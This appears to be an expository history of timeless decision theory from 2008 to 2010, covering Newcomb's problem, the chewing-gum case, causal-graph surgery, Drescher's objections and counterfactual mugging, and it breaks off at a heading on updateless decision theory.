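# The development of timeless decision theory, 2008 to 2010

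## What problem was the theory meant to solve, and what did Yudkowsky say about it in 2008?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a rule for choosing between actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, developed it in the 2000s. Someone who follows TDT chooses as though setting the output of their own computation everywhere it is run or predicted. Yudkowsky announced the theory on a blog in January 2008 and described its parts on the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. The institute published his unfinished manuscript on it in 2010.

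Philosophers had by then spent about thirty years arguing over two other rules. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the effects they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by how good an outcome the agent should expect on learning that he or she had done it. The two rankings agree for most choices, because learning that someone has done something mainly tells us about its effects. They can differ when a choice is also evidence about something it cannot affect.

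### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. Yudkowsky gave his version in the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on 31 January 2008. A superintelligence called Omega sets down two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the person would take only box B. Omega has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

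The predictor need not be infallible for the puzzle to arise. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the 2010 manuscript, works through the sums for one that is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, each choice counts as evidence of what the predictor foresaw:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

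A follower of CDT starts from the fact that nothing can now change what is in box B. Let p be the probability they assign to the box being full. Taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the value of p, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. A friend who could see into box B would know that the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone, whether box B held a million dollars or nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that two-boxing was the prevailing view among decision theorists.

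### The case against EDT

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, anyone who favoured one box could simply adopt EDT. The trouble comes from a second kind of case, which the manuscript calls Solomon's problem and presents as a medical story. People who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A further study then turns up a gene that makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. The death rates, split by gene, are these:

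| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the death rate by ten percentage points among carriers of the gene and by three among non-carriers. Gum-chewers die more often than other people only because so many of them carry the gene.

Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers are carriers. About 85% of chewers would die of abscesses, against about 15% of non-chewers. A follower of EDT who has not had a genetic test compares those two figures and gives up gum, which is the worse choice in both columns of the table. A follower of CDT treats the probability of carrying the gene, q, as the same whether or not they chew. Chewing then cuts the risk of death by 0.10q + 0.03(1 − q), which is positive for every q, so they chew.

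Philosophers have told this story in several forms. *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice, lists a 1980 version by Brian Skyrms, in which a lesion in the artery wall both hardens the arteries and makes people eat more cholesterol, although the cholesterol is good for them. The version that came up most on LessWrong is the smoking lesion, where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes, which are themselves harmless. Defenders of EDT have a reply, usually called the tickle defence. The gene presumably works through an urge to chew, and a person who has noticed the urge already has evidence of the gene, so chewing adds no further evidence. The defence works only if agents can observe their own motives fairly well, and philosophers disagree about how well it defends EDT.

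Yudkowsky wanted a single rule that recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post of August 2009, he wrote that CDT loses on Newcomb's problem and that refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion case is "even crazier". He added that people rewriting their own source code would program themselves to one-box and smoke, a combination that neither standard rule recommends. He was not the only person looking for such a rule. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged in May 2007 about a procedure with both properties that Joshua Von Korff had apparently devised.

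The same two cases limit what we can infer from one-boxers' wealth. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) accepts that followers of EDT tend to end up far richer in Newcomb problems, but argues that this doesn't vindicate EDT, because the success does not generalise.

### The post of January 2008

Yudkowsky's post sets out his reasons for wanting a new decision theory. It contains almost no technical decision theory, and he conceded that he had no knockdown criticism of CDT. His first reason was that "rational agents should WIN", by which he meant that they should get whatever they value, which may well include other people's happiness. He held that if a rule's followers predictably end up poorer because of what they choose, the rule is a wrong account of rationality.

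Two-boxers typically answer that Omega has simply decided to pay people for being irrational. Yudkowsky replied that Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whatever their reasoning. He contrasted this with imaginary beings that reward people for having a particular gene, or for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order. A decision rule could not fairly be blamed for losing to either of those beings. In the 2010 manuscript, he used this distinction to define the problems on which a decision rule can fairly be judged.

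He also quoted at length a defence of two-boxing from James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In Joyce's version, a psychologist makes the prediction and the million dollars goes into a bank account. Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and is rich. Asked why she is not rich too, Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money, and that the psychologist knew this, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses. In Joyce's view, Rachel can say yes and still hold that taking the $1,000 was right given the options she faced, because she is wishing that she had faced Irene's options instead.

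Yudkowsky replied that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's mere choices. Rachel might sensibly envy Irene's genes or cheerful temperament. But the psychologist rewards only the choice, so Rachel envies only a disposition to choose differently. Since she is free to choose differently, Yudkowsky's advice was to "just do the act you envy."

It is doubtful that this, as it stands, answers Joyce's point. When Rachel chooses, her account is already either full or empty, and if it is empty, refusing the $1,000 leaves her with nothing. Joyce evaluates her act with the prediction held fixed, while Yudkowsky lets the prediction vary with the act, arguing that the only way to be the type who refuses is to refuse. They agree on every dollar amount, but Yudkowsky's post gives no general method for deciding what to hold fixed. Two-boxers' position has changed little since. Wolfgang Schwarz,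 criticising a successor to TDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), discusses a variant in which both boxes are transparent. He grants that almost all one-boxers in that variant leave with a million dollars, but still holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice, since it guarantees $1,000 more.

Part of the post appeals to the reader's intuitions. Yudkowsky replaced the money with medicine. Box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing the reader's dying daughter, and box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He asked whether the reader would wish that taking only box B were the reasonable choice. He thought it odd that someone might spend an extra hour looking for an argument for taking one box purely because finding it would benefit them. A committed follower of CDT can admit to the wish, as Rachel does, without changing their mind.

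A different argument, from Yudkowsky's own field of self-modifying AI, relies only on things that followers of CDT already accept. They agree that a person who can make a binding commitment before Omega's inspection should commit to taking one box, since the commitment then causes Omega to fill box B. A program with access to its own source code can easily bind itself in this way. An AI built to use CDT would therefore rewrite itself to take one box if it expected to meet Newcomb's problem. If it expected problems of this general kind without knowing their details, it would have to give itself a disposition that does well on them in general. The argument does not refute Rachel, who can agree that committing in advance would have been wise and still take both boxes now that the prediction is in the past. But it gives a practical reason to look for the better disposition directly, and Yudkowsky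 asked whether anyone could specify such a disposition formally.

In January 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had developed a mathematical decision theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem without giving absurd results elsewhere. He acknowledged that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to make and that the mathematics is the hard part, but readers had only his word that he had worked it out. When he tried to write the theory up, he found himself starting "a small book", and he shelved it because he wrote slowly and had more important books to write. He said he would return to it only if it might be accepted as a PhD thesis.

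### Earlier versions of the idea

The post therefore announced an existing theory, whose central idea dates back at least to May 2003. That month, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *Re: Status of Superrationality*, a message to the Extropians mailing list for people interested in future technology, that resolving Newcomb's problem "requires a timeless formulation of decision theory", with ordinary decision theory as a special case. He was answering Hal Finney, who had reported the consensus among game theorists that the choice with the greater payoff can still be irrational.

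Yudkowsky called his own principle the Golden Law. Its descriptive form is that identical or sufficiently similar decision processes give identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they run. Its prescriptive form is that people should decide as if they controlled the "Platonic output" of the mathematical object that represents their decision system, meaning the computation's mathematical result, whichever brain or machine runs it. Six years later, he summarized TDT in very similar terms in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

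It is unclear how much else he had in 2003. The message contains no worked calculation and does not discuss anything like the chewing-gum case. Yudkowsky also cited with approval a simpler formulation by Wei Dai, who later devised updateless decision theory. Under Dai's formulation, one compares the state of the multiverse given that one chooses A with its state given that one chooses B. If "given that" is read as an ordinary conditional probability, this is EDT, and anyone applying it would give up the gum. Yudkowsky may have developed the parts of TDT that distinguish it from EDT at any time between then and the start of 2008, and the 2008 post gives no date for them.

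The subject line of the 2003 message points to an older idea, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, which concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Hofstadter (1985), in essays collected in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that players who know each other to be equally rational should expect to reach the same answer. They therefore need to compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and so they cooperate. David Lewis had already connected the dilemma to Newcomb's problem in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), arguing that it consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Lewis himself argued for defecting. The weak point in Hofstadter's argument is the assumption that two people reason alike, which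 is far easier to accept for two copies of one program.

Wei Dai and Finney had discussed copies of this sort in July 2002. Finney (2002), in *Re: SSA and game theory*, took up a puzzle of Dai's in which two copies of one person must each pick option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If both pick option 1, the person wins a television and a stereo. If both pick option 2, the person wins two televisions. The person values one television more than the stereo, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that averages over the single prizes it might be winning picks option 2, while a copy that treats its choice as settling what both copies do picks option 1. Dai later judged that Finney's contribution came "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT".

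The most similar published work is Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which came out in May 2006. Drescher defends taking one box, and also cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, using what he calls a subjunctive means-end relation, which links an act to a state of affairs that would hold if one acted that way, even though the act does not cause it. He accepts that it can therefore be rational to act for the sake of something one already knows to be the case. A review of *Good and Real* on Naturalism.org describes this as thoroughly counter-intuitive and says Drescher does not make it intuitive, at least on a first reading. Drescher's relation plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's Platonic output, though he did not give a formal procedure for calculating with it.

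Yudkowsky continued to use the theory in 2008 without naming it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he revealed that it had been the "hidden background" to "Causality and Moral Responsibility", one of his posts on free will from that year. In that post he had argued that upbringing and education determine which person faces a decision, but the decision is still up to that person. *Ingredients* also lists "Timeless Control" and "Thou Art Physics" as further explanations of the theory, written to reconcile choice with determinism, and refers readers to "Possibility and Could-ness" for why people find the two hard to combine. In these posts he argues that effective choice requires determinism, because a person's deliberation can settle what happens only if the outcome depends lawfully on it.

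## How does timeless decision theory choose an action?

Yudkowsky published the workings of TDT on 19 August 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which he offered as a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader could recreate the theory. He was replying to a complaint from Wei Dai, who had recently posted his own proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. When Dai learned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, he asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned this earlier and saved everyone the guesswork. Logical uncertainty means not knowing the result of a computation despite knowing its full definition, as with a long multiplication one has yet to work out.

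In outline, an agent using TDT draws a causal graph of its situation that includes the unknown results of computations, among them its own decision. The agent takes its starting state as given. It then sets the result of its decision in the graph to each available action in turn, works out what would follow, and picks the action with the best expected outcome.

### Causal graphs, screening off and surgery

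Yudkowsky took his causal graphs from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. The 2010 manuscript uses the example of a slippery pavement. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The graph also shows which variables are independent given others. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on and that it isn't raining learns nothing more about whether the pavement is wet from being told the season. In Pearl's vocabulary, rain and sprinkler together screen off the season from the wetness.

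Knowing a common cause has a similar effect. Suppose someone rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. A helper at each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are correlated. For example, if the sum in Mongolia is 10, the slip shows at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. But for anyone who has read the slip, the Mongolian sum gives no further information about the Neptune sum. Under Pearl's rules, two variables must be independent if neither influences the other and we know all their common causes and none of their common effects. If they remain correlated, the graph is missing a common cause.

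Surgery is Pearl's way of separating acting from observing. Seeing a wet pavement makes rain more likely, but pouring a bucket of water on the pavement does not. To calculate the effects of the bucket, we set "wet" by hand and delete the arrows into it from rain and sprinkler. The pavement becomes more slippery, while rain and season keep the probabilities they had before. With this notation, the two older decision rules differ by one symbol:

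- EDT: the value of act a is the sum over outcomes x of u(x) × p(x | a)
- CDT: the value of act a is the sum over outcomes x of u(x) × p(x | do(a))

Here u(x) is how much the agent values x, and "do(a)" marks surgery on the physical act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. influences both the prediction and the choice at 8 a.m. Surgery on the choice cuts its link to the state of mind, so the contents of box B stay the same whichever choice the agent evaluates.

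Yudkowsky thought this calculation gave bad forecasts as well as bad advice. A person who takes both boxes and believes that box B is as likely to be full for them as for people in general will almost always be wrong. A follower of CDT can reply that the surgery is only for comparing acts, and that they can forecast the outcome separately.

### Why the graph needs a node for an unknown result

Yudkowsky's case for changing the graphs starts with an example that involves no decision. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, will each compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and is satisfied that each will do this multiplication correctly. The observer has not worked out the answer, but has heard from a trustworthy source that it is either 669,186 or 669,168.

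To the observer, each calculator has a 50% chance of showing 669,186. The chance that both show it is also 50%, because they are doing the same calculation. An ordinary causal graph gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% instead. The observer knows the complete initial state of both machines, including anything they share because the same factory made them, so the graph has no unobserved common cause left and the two displays must be independent in it.

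Treating the two displays as independent would cost the observer money. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Mongolia shows 669,186, or $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if Neptune shows 669,168. If the displays were independent, a ticket that pays $100 when both happen would be worth $25. But the calculators cannot disagree, so that ticket is worthless, and Yudkowsky would not have the observer pay even ten cents for it.

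He fixes this by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Inspecting the machines does not reveal the node's value, so it can serve as the missing common cause. People cannot observe this value directly, but they can infer it from a physical process, such as a display or a sum on paper, and then know what to expect of every other machine doing the same calculation. They can do this even when the machines are unreliable. If two calculators show the same answer and a third shows a different one, most people would conclude that the shared answer is probably correct, just as they would infer any hidden cause from its effects.

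Yudkowsky calls the new node the "Platonic output", but he disclaims any belief that computations exist in a Platonic realm. The node represents a gap in someone's knowledge, and a reasoner who could see every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need it. Some statisticians would object that probabilities do not apply to 678 × 987 because it is a fixed number. Yudkowsky answers with a forced choice between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The second gamble is fatal about 94% of the time, so a sensible person who has not done the multiplication takes the first, and thereby treats the unknown answer as having a probability.

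### The decision formula

The formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* applies surgery to a node of this new kind. The agent chooses the action A that maximises the sum, over all outcomes O, of

U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

U(O) is the value of the outcome to the agent, as in the two older rules. The symbol □→ stands for a counterfactual, meaning that if the left side were true, the right side would be true. The "if" of formal logic is unsuitable here because it makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. *Decision theory* (2009), a LessWrong post from the following month, illustrates this with a piece of butter that nobody heated. Under formal logic's "if", it is true both that the butter would have melted at 150°F and that it would not have. An agent has to evaluate actions it will not take, so it needs a definite method for evaluating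 such conditionals, and TDT uses surgery.

"This computation" refers to the evaluation of the formula itself. A program can refer to its own result by a standard self-reference trick, related to the one that lets a program print its own source code. Surgery cuts the arrows into the node for that result, which prevents a contradiction that Gary Drescher had pointed out in a LessWrong comment. Suppose that action 6 is worth 6, action 7 is worth 7, and so on. An agent that has already valued action 7 turns to action 6 and reasons: "I always choose the best action, so if I choose action 6, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but it contradicts the known value of action 6. With the arrows cut, the agent can't infer anything from a supposed result about the reasons that would have led to it. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky posted on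 20 August 2009 in reply to Drescher, adds that the cut may prevent an endless regress in which the formula's output must be calculated before it can be calculated.

The condition "rest of universe" covers everything else the agent knows, including the initial state of its own computation (its program, preferences and memories before it decides). Surgery discards any evidence the output would have provided about its causes. But a gene or an upbringing can affect a decision only by shaping that initial state. If the agent already knows the state, its choice provides no further evidence about either cause, so surgery discards no information.

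However, the agent recalculates anything that depends on its output, even a fact it has already observed. Yudkowsky's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at predicting people finds a selfish traveller dying of thirst in the desert, and will give him a lift only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they reach the city. Nobody can enforce the deal. A follower of CDT or EDT would see no reason to pay once he was safe in the city, so he never gets the lift. A follower of TDT reasons that if his computation had yielded "don't pay", the driver would have left him in the desert, so he pays, although he can see that he is already in the city.

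### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Andy, whom the Predictor copies and simulates. The graph has one node for the result of Andy's decision computation. One arrow runs from this node to the simulated choice, which determines what goes into box B, and another runs to the choice Andy makes later. The argument for using a single node is the same as for the calculators. An observer who had examined Andy and the simulation completely would still be unsure what either would choose, but would expect them to make the same choice.

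Andy now tries each value of the node. If he sets it to "one box", the simulation takes one box, the Predictor fills box B, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "two boxes", the simulation takes both, box B stays empty, and he gets $1,000. So he takes one box. A follower of CDT would make the cut lower down, at Andy's physical act, which does not affect the simulation.

In the chewing-gum case, the urge to chew is part of the initial state, so the agent notices it and revises the probability of carrying the gene before evaluating either action. Suppose the urge makes that probability 95%. Setting the output to "chew" or "don't chew" leaves it at 95%, because no arrow runs from the decision to the gene. At the death rates given earlier, the agent's risk of dying is about 85% with gum and 95% without, so it chews.

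A follower of CDT also chews. In Yudkowsky's account, though, that person uses the proportion of carriers in the general population, and so underestimates the danger they are in. The three rules differ in what they allow to vary with the choice:

| | Prediction in Newcomb's problem | Gene in the chewing-gum case |
|---|---|---|
| EDT (without the tickle defence) | varies | varies |
| CDT | fixed | fixed |
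| TDT | varies | fixed |

This supplies the general method that Yudkowsky's 2008 post lacked. Whatever lies downstream of the agent's computation varies, and everything else stays fixed.

The treatment of the gene borrows from the tickle defence of EDT, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and it also assumes that agents know their own preferences. He wrote that an agent unable to observe its own preferences already falls outside TDT as formulated. A reader raised a harder version in which everyone wants to smoke and the gene only strengthens the desire. Smokers may then be unable to tell by introspection whether their desire is the stronger kind. The agent may misjudge its risk of cancer as a result, but its choice seems less affected. Its decision still has no effect on whether it has the gene, so it smokes anyway.

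Drescher raised a more basic worry, that Yudkowsky might be assuming the answer to Newcomb's problem by letting surgery on one copy of a computation alter the others. Yudkowsky replied that the calculators require the extra node whatever one thinks about Newcomb's problem, and he invited readers to find another graph that fits the same facts. His reply makes a good case for the node, but a two-boxer could accept the whole graph and still perform surgery on the physical act instead. The manuscript acknowledges that one can analyse problems with these diagrams without adopting TDT's procedure for choosing. The case for performing surgery at the node therefore has to rest on the results, which means it depends on Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about winning.

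### The gaps Yudkowsky admitted

Yudkowsky estimated that TDT, set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but he had no general procedure for setting it up. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges "visible incompletenesses" in generating graphs that contain computations, especially when the computations depend on or reason about one another. The story supplies the graph in a philosopher's puzzle, but a real-life agent would have to discover it, which he regarded as no easier than building a full artificial intelligence. He still defended TDT as an improvement on CDT because CDT's proponents had taken their counterfactuals as given.

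Some kinds of imperfect prediction are hard to represent in the theory's graphs. If a predictor simulates the agent and then garbles the result 10% of the time, we can add a random error to the arrow between the node and the prediction. The expected values are then the same as under EDT, so the agent still takes one box. But a predictor might instead judge people by their faces or their blog posts. Such a predictor runs a different computation, whose result is only loosely connected to the agent's. Yudkowsky listed computations "uncertainly correlated" with others among the things he could not yet represent in a graph. When Drescher later asked about dependence between computations, Yudkowsky suggested only that one might "fall back on probability distributions" in the untidy cases.

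Dai found a different gap within hours. Omega has two AIs that use TDT and asks a player to submit a third. It shows the third program to the other two, then pairs programs at random for a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each program 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. If the player submits a program using TDT, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. If the player submits one using CDT, each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to be paired with it or with the other TDT program. Omega's AIs get 2.5 on average if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate, and the CDT program defects and gets 6.

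Yudkowsky answered that the case was outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for, because Omega's AIs respond to how the player's choice depends on theirs. He also questioned whether the AIs would cooperate, since they might defect against CDT programs to discourage people from submitting them. TDT did not determine which side settles its policy first when neither is first in time. He called this incompleteness about "logical ordering" the "real key issue".

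### Drescher's metacircular theory

Drescher had made his point about actions 6 and 7 while proposing his own theory, metacircular decision theory. He observed that an agent using any decision rule must ignore some facts when it considers a hypothetical action, and he proposed letting the agent choose which ones. The agent would ignore whichever set of facts led to the best outcome, then apply the same test to that choice, and so on until repeating the test changed nothing.

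In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky objected that the agent needs some decision theory to judge which choice of facts is best, and that different starting theories may lead to different results. Suppose an agent using CDT applies the test at 7 a.m. It will adopt TDT for any predictor that examines it after 7, because switching will affect what the predictor finds. It will keep CDT for predictors that examined it earlier, because nothing it does now can affect what they found. The resulting hybrid passes Drescher's test but still gets only $1,000 if Omega scanned it before 7. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had a test of reflective consistency, which a rule passes if its users would not wish to replace it, but not yet a complete theory.

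Drescher largely agreed. He called his own proposal hastily specified and too simple-minded, and he judged TDT more promising than any other decision theory he knew, including his own. But he suggested describing TDT differently. If he and Yudkowsky played a single Prisoner's Dilemma, they would run the same computation only at a level of abstraction that left out whose points each of them cared about. Drescher preferred to reason as one particular person, for whom it is true that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky does too, rather than begin by identifying himself with that abstraction. He thought the two descriptions were equivalent, but neither specified how alike two computations must be for one choice to determine the output of both.

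### The digit of pi

Drescher returned to this question on 4 February 2010 in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if, given what we currently know, supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about the output of D. Drescher constructed a case in which this definition leads TDT to make the wrong choice.

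The case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor runs two programs, D and E. D determines whether the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. E determines whether a very distant digit of pi is zero, which the agent can only rate as 10% likely. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of the programs outputs yes.

An agent that sees the million knows that exactly one answer was yes. If it takes one box, D's answer was yes, so the digit is not zero. If it takes both, D's answer was no, so the digit is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on the agent's decision. An agent that wanted the digit to be zero badly enough would therefore take both boxes to make it so, even though nobody can choose the digits of pi. Drescher pointed out that over many trials the digit would be zero 10% of the time for one-boxers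 and two-boxers alike. One-boxers would find the million in 90% of trials and two-boxers in 10%.

Yudkowsky accepted that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. The first was a full account of which mathematical facts make others true, so that one could perform surgery on mathematics. The second, which he preferred, was to treat facts learned by looking differently from facts learned by proof. The agent knows that exactly one answer was yes only because it has looked into a box. The graph should therefore show the contents of the box as an effect of both D and E, so that changing D would change the contents without changing the digit.

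Drescher doubted that looking could be clearly distinguished from proving. Someone who reads a theorem off the screen of an automatic prover has arguably done both. The predictor could also tell the agent that, as a mathematical consequence of the laws of physics, the box holds a million, and the agent would learn this without looking. He objected to the first repair because a module that could work out mathematical counterfactuals could answer the original decision problem directly, making the rest of TDT unnecessary.

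Yudkowsky then proposed that once any physical process has finished computing the agent's decision, the graph should treat the result as an ordinary physical event, from which later observations descend. He admitted that this rule looked ad hoc, but it also handled a second puzzle. In this puzzle, Omega truthfully tells the agent that the agent and some Agent X make the same choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and X turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If Omega learned that the choices match by running the agent and reading the paper, this gives the agent no control over the paper, so the agent should defect. Some readers disagreed, arguing that once Omega has spoken, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain possible. Yudkowsky said he could only hope that his rule was a special case of something more elegant. Drescher asked him to set out the revised theory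 in one place and define "dependency".

Dai's own rule needed no such repair to handle the digit of pi, because it compares whole plans before taking account of what the agent sees. For illustration, he valued a zero digit at $1 billion. Planning to take one box on seeing the million is then worth about $100.9 million on average, and planning to take both is worth about $100.1 million. The digit contributes the same $100 million to each plan, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Drescher agreed that one-boxing was correct but thought Dai might have assumed the answer in how he described the problem. If the description gives the predictor a separate program that merely happens to match the agent's, the same method recommends taking both boxes. Drescher wanted a principle for choosing between the two descriptions.

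## What did counterfactual mugging show, and how did updateless decision theory answer it?

Dai's rule compares whole plans in advance. The usual argument for doing so is an earlier puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, which LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov posted on 19 March 2009. Omega tells someone that it has tossed a fair coin, and asks them for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid them $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is truthful and can work out what they would have done.

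Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands tails, anyone who pays is $100 poorer and gets nothing in return.

Nesov set up the problem to exclude the easy reasons for paying. The person hears about the deal only after the toss, so they cannot bind themselves beforehand, for example by signing a contract that costs them $1,000 if they refuse. They will never meet Omega again. The coin lands tails in practically every parallel branch of the universe, so they cannot hope that another version of them collects the money. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a benefit that exists only in a counterfactual could be "an example of winning", the standard Yudkowsky had set in 2008.

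A commenter pointed out that Joshua Von Korff had come up with the same problem by 2007. Drescher's *Good and Real* contains a related one, a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone whether it looks full or empty, and Omega errs 1% of the time. Even an agent who would always take only box B will therefore occasionally find it empty and leave with nothing.

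### Whether to pay

Followers of CDT, EDT and TDT all refuse to pay Omega. A follower of CDT refuses because paying causes nothing except the loss of $100. A follower of EDT refuses because they already know that the coin landed tails, so paying would tell them only that they are $100 poorer.

TDT gives the same answer for a less obvious reason. Setting the agent's output to "pay" changes what Omega predicted, but Omega acts on that prediction only after heads. The agent takes the coin's result as given because the result does not depend on the decision. In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, the rescue does depend on the decision to pay.

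In the comments on Nesov's post, the main argument for paying Omega was the one about self-modifying AI that Yudkowsky had used for Newcomb's problem. A machine that expected offers like this would modify itself to pay, since being a machine that pays gains it $4,950 per offer on average. A commenter called MBlume suggested the general principle that, for a rational agent, "What would you do in this situation?" and "What would you want to commit to doing in it?" should have the same answer. He had first proposed doing whatever one's past self would have committed to "given perfect knowledge", but noticed that perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss.

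The best objection to paying is that a person's preferred commitment depends on what they know. Before the toss, they would prefer to commit to paying, but after hearing that the coin landed tails, they would prefer to have committed to refusing. One commenter asked which state of information should count, and thought the natural choice was the one he was actually in. The argument from self-modification does not resolve this, because it shows only what a machine would do to itself before the toss. A machine that first considers the matter afterwards has no such reason to change.

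Other arguments for paying were weaker. One supporter imagined Omega arriving after heads and explaining that it would have given $10,000 to someone willing to pay after tails. Anyone would then wish they had been willing, but they would wish the same if the prize were $100 and the payment $10,000, which would be a terrible bet. Another suggestion was that the person asked to pay might be a simulation inside Omega's prediction, in which case paying would earn the real person $10,000. This gives even a follower of CDT a reason to pay, but it assumes that Omega predicts by simulating people in full, when it might only need to check which decision theory they follow.

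A commenter also invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose someone will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. With Nesov's amounts, a disposition to pay is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and a disposition to refuse is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. Supporters of paying replied that in Nesov's problem the person has met Omega. Another commenter objected that this reply updates on the observation of meeting Omega, even though supporters tell people not to update on the coin's result.

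MBlume returned to the question of the starting odds on 20 July 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*. He replaced the coin with a marble in an urn, either red or blue, and made the possible gain and loss equal. The person has studied the evidence about the marble for years, and their estimate has risen and fallen. A prediction market they knew nothing about has tracked the same question. Omega then looks at the marble and reports the colour that costs them money. Whether they should pay depends on which of these past probabilities is used to calculate the expected value, and the argument for paying after a coin toss does not determine which one to use.

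### The problems Yudkowsky could not solve

Yudkowsky's post from the same day, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, prompted MBlume. It described three problems for which Yudkowsky had no general theory. Someone on the Singularity Institute's summer programme had asked for a research problem that could be given to others, and he thought these were the only suitable ones.

The first problem was counterfactual mugging, with a payment of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, again because an agent that could modify itself before the coin toss would make itself pay, but TDT did not give that answer. He wanted to decide "as if" he did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no formal way to make a choice in one state of knowledge depend on the choice he would have made in another.

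The second came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four left out an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six gain. But the new division leaves out four others, who can be recruited in the same way, and the cycle never ends. Readers pointed out that game theorists already knew this situation as an "empty core" and had no very good solution. Yudkowsky wanted to know what ideal agents would do in it.

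Yudkowsky's third problem concerned agents that predict one another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent wants to cooperate only if the other agent's cooperation depends on its own, and not merely because the other will cooperate. The other agent wants the same, so their conditions refer to each other in an endless regress. Two identical agents in identical positions can escape it by expecting to reach the same answer. TDT handled this case, as well as cases where the other party's behaviour depended simply on the agent's choice, as Omega's does in Newcomb's problem. He did not know how to extend it to many agents with different options. In August, Dai's puzzle about the three submitted programs added the question of who acts first when such agents bargain.

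One reader compared the request to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before he had published general relativity.

### How updateless decision theory works

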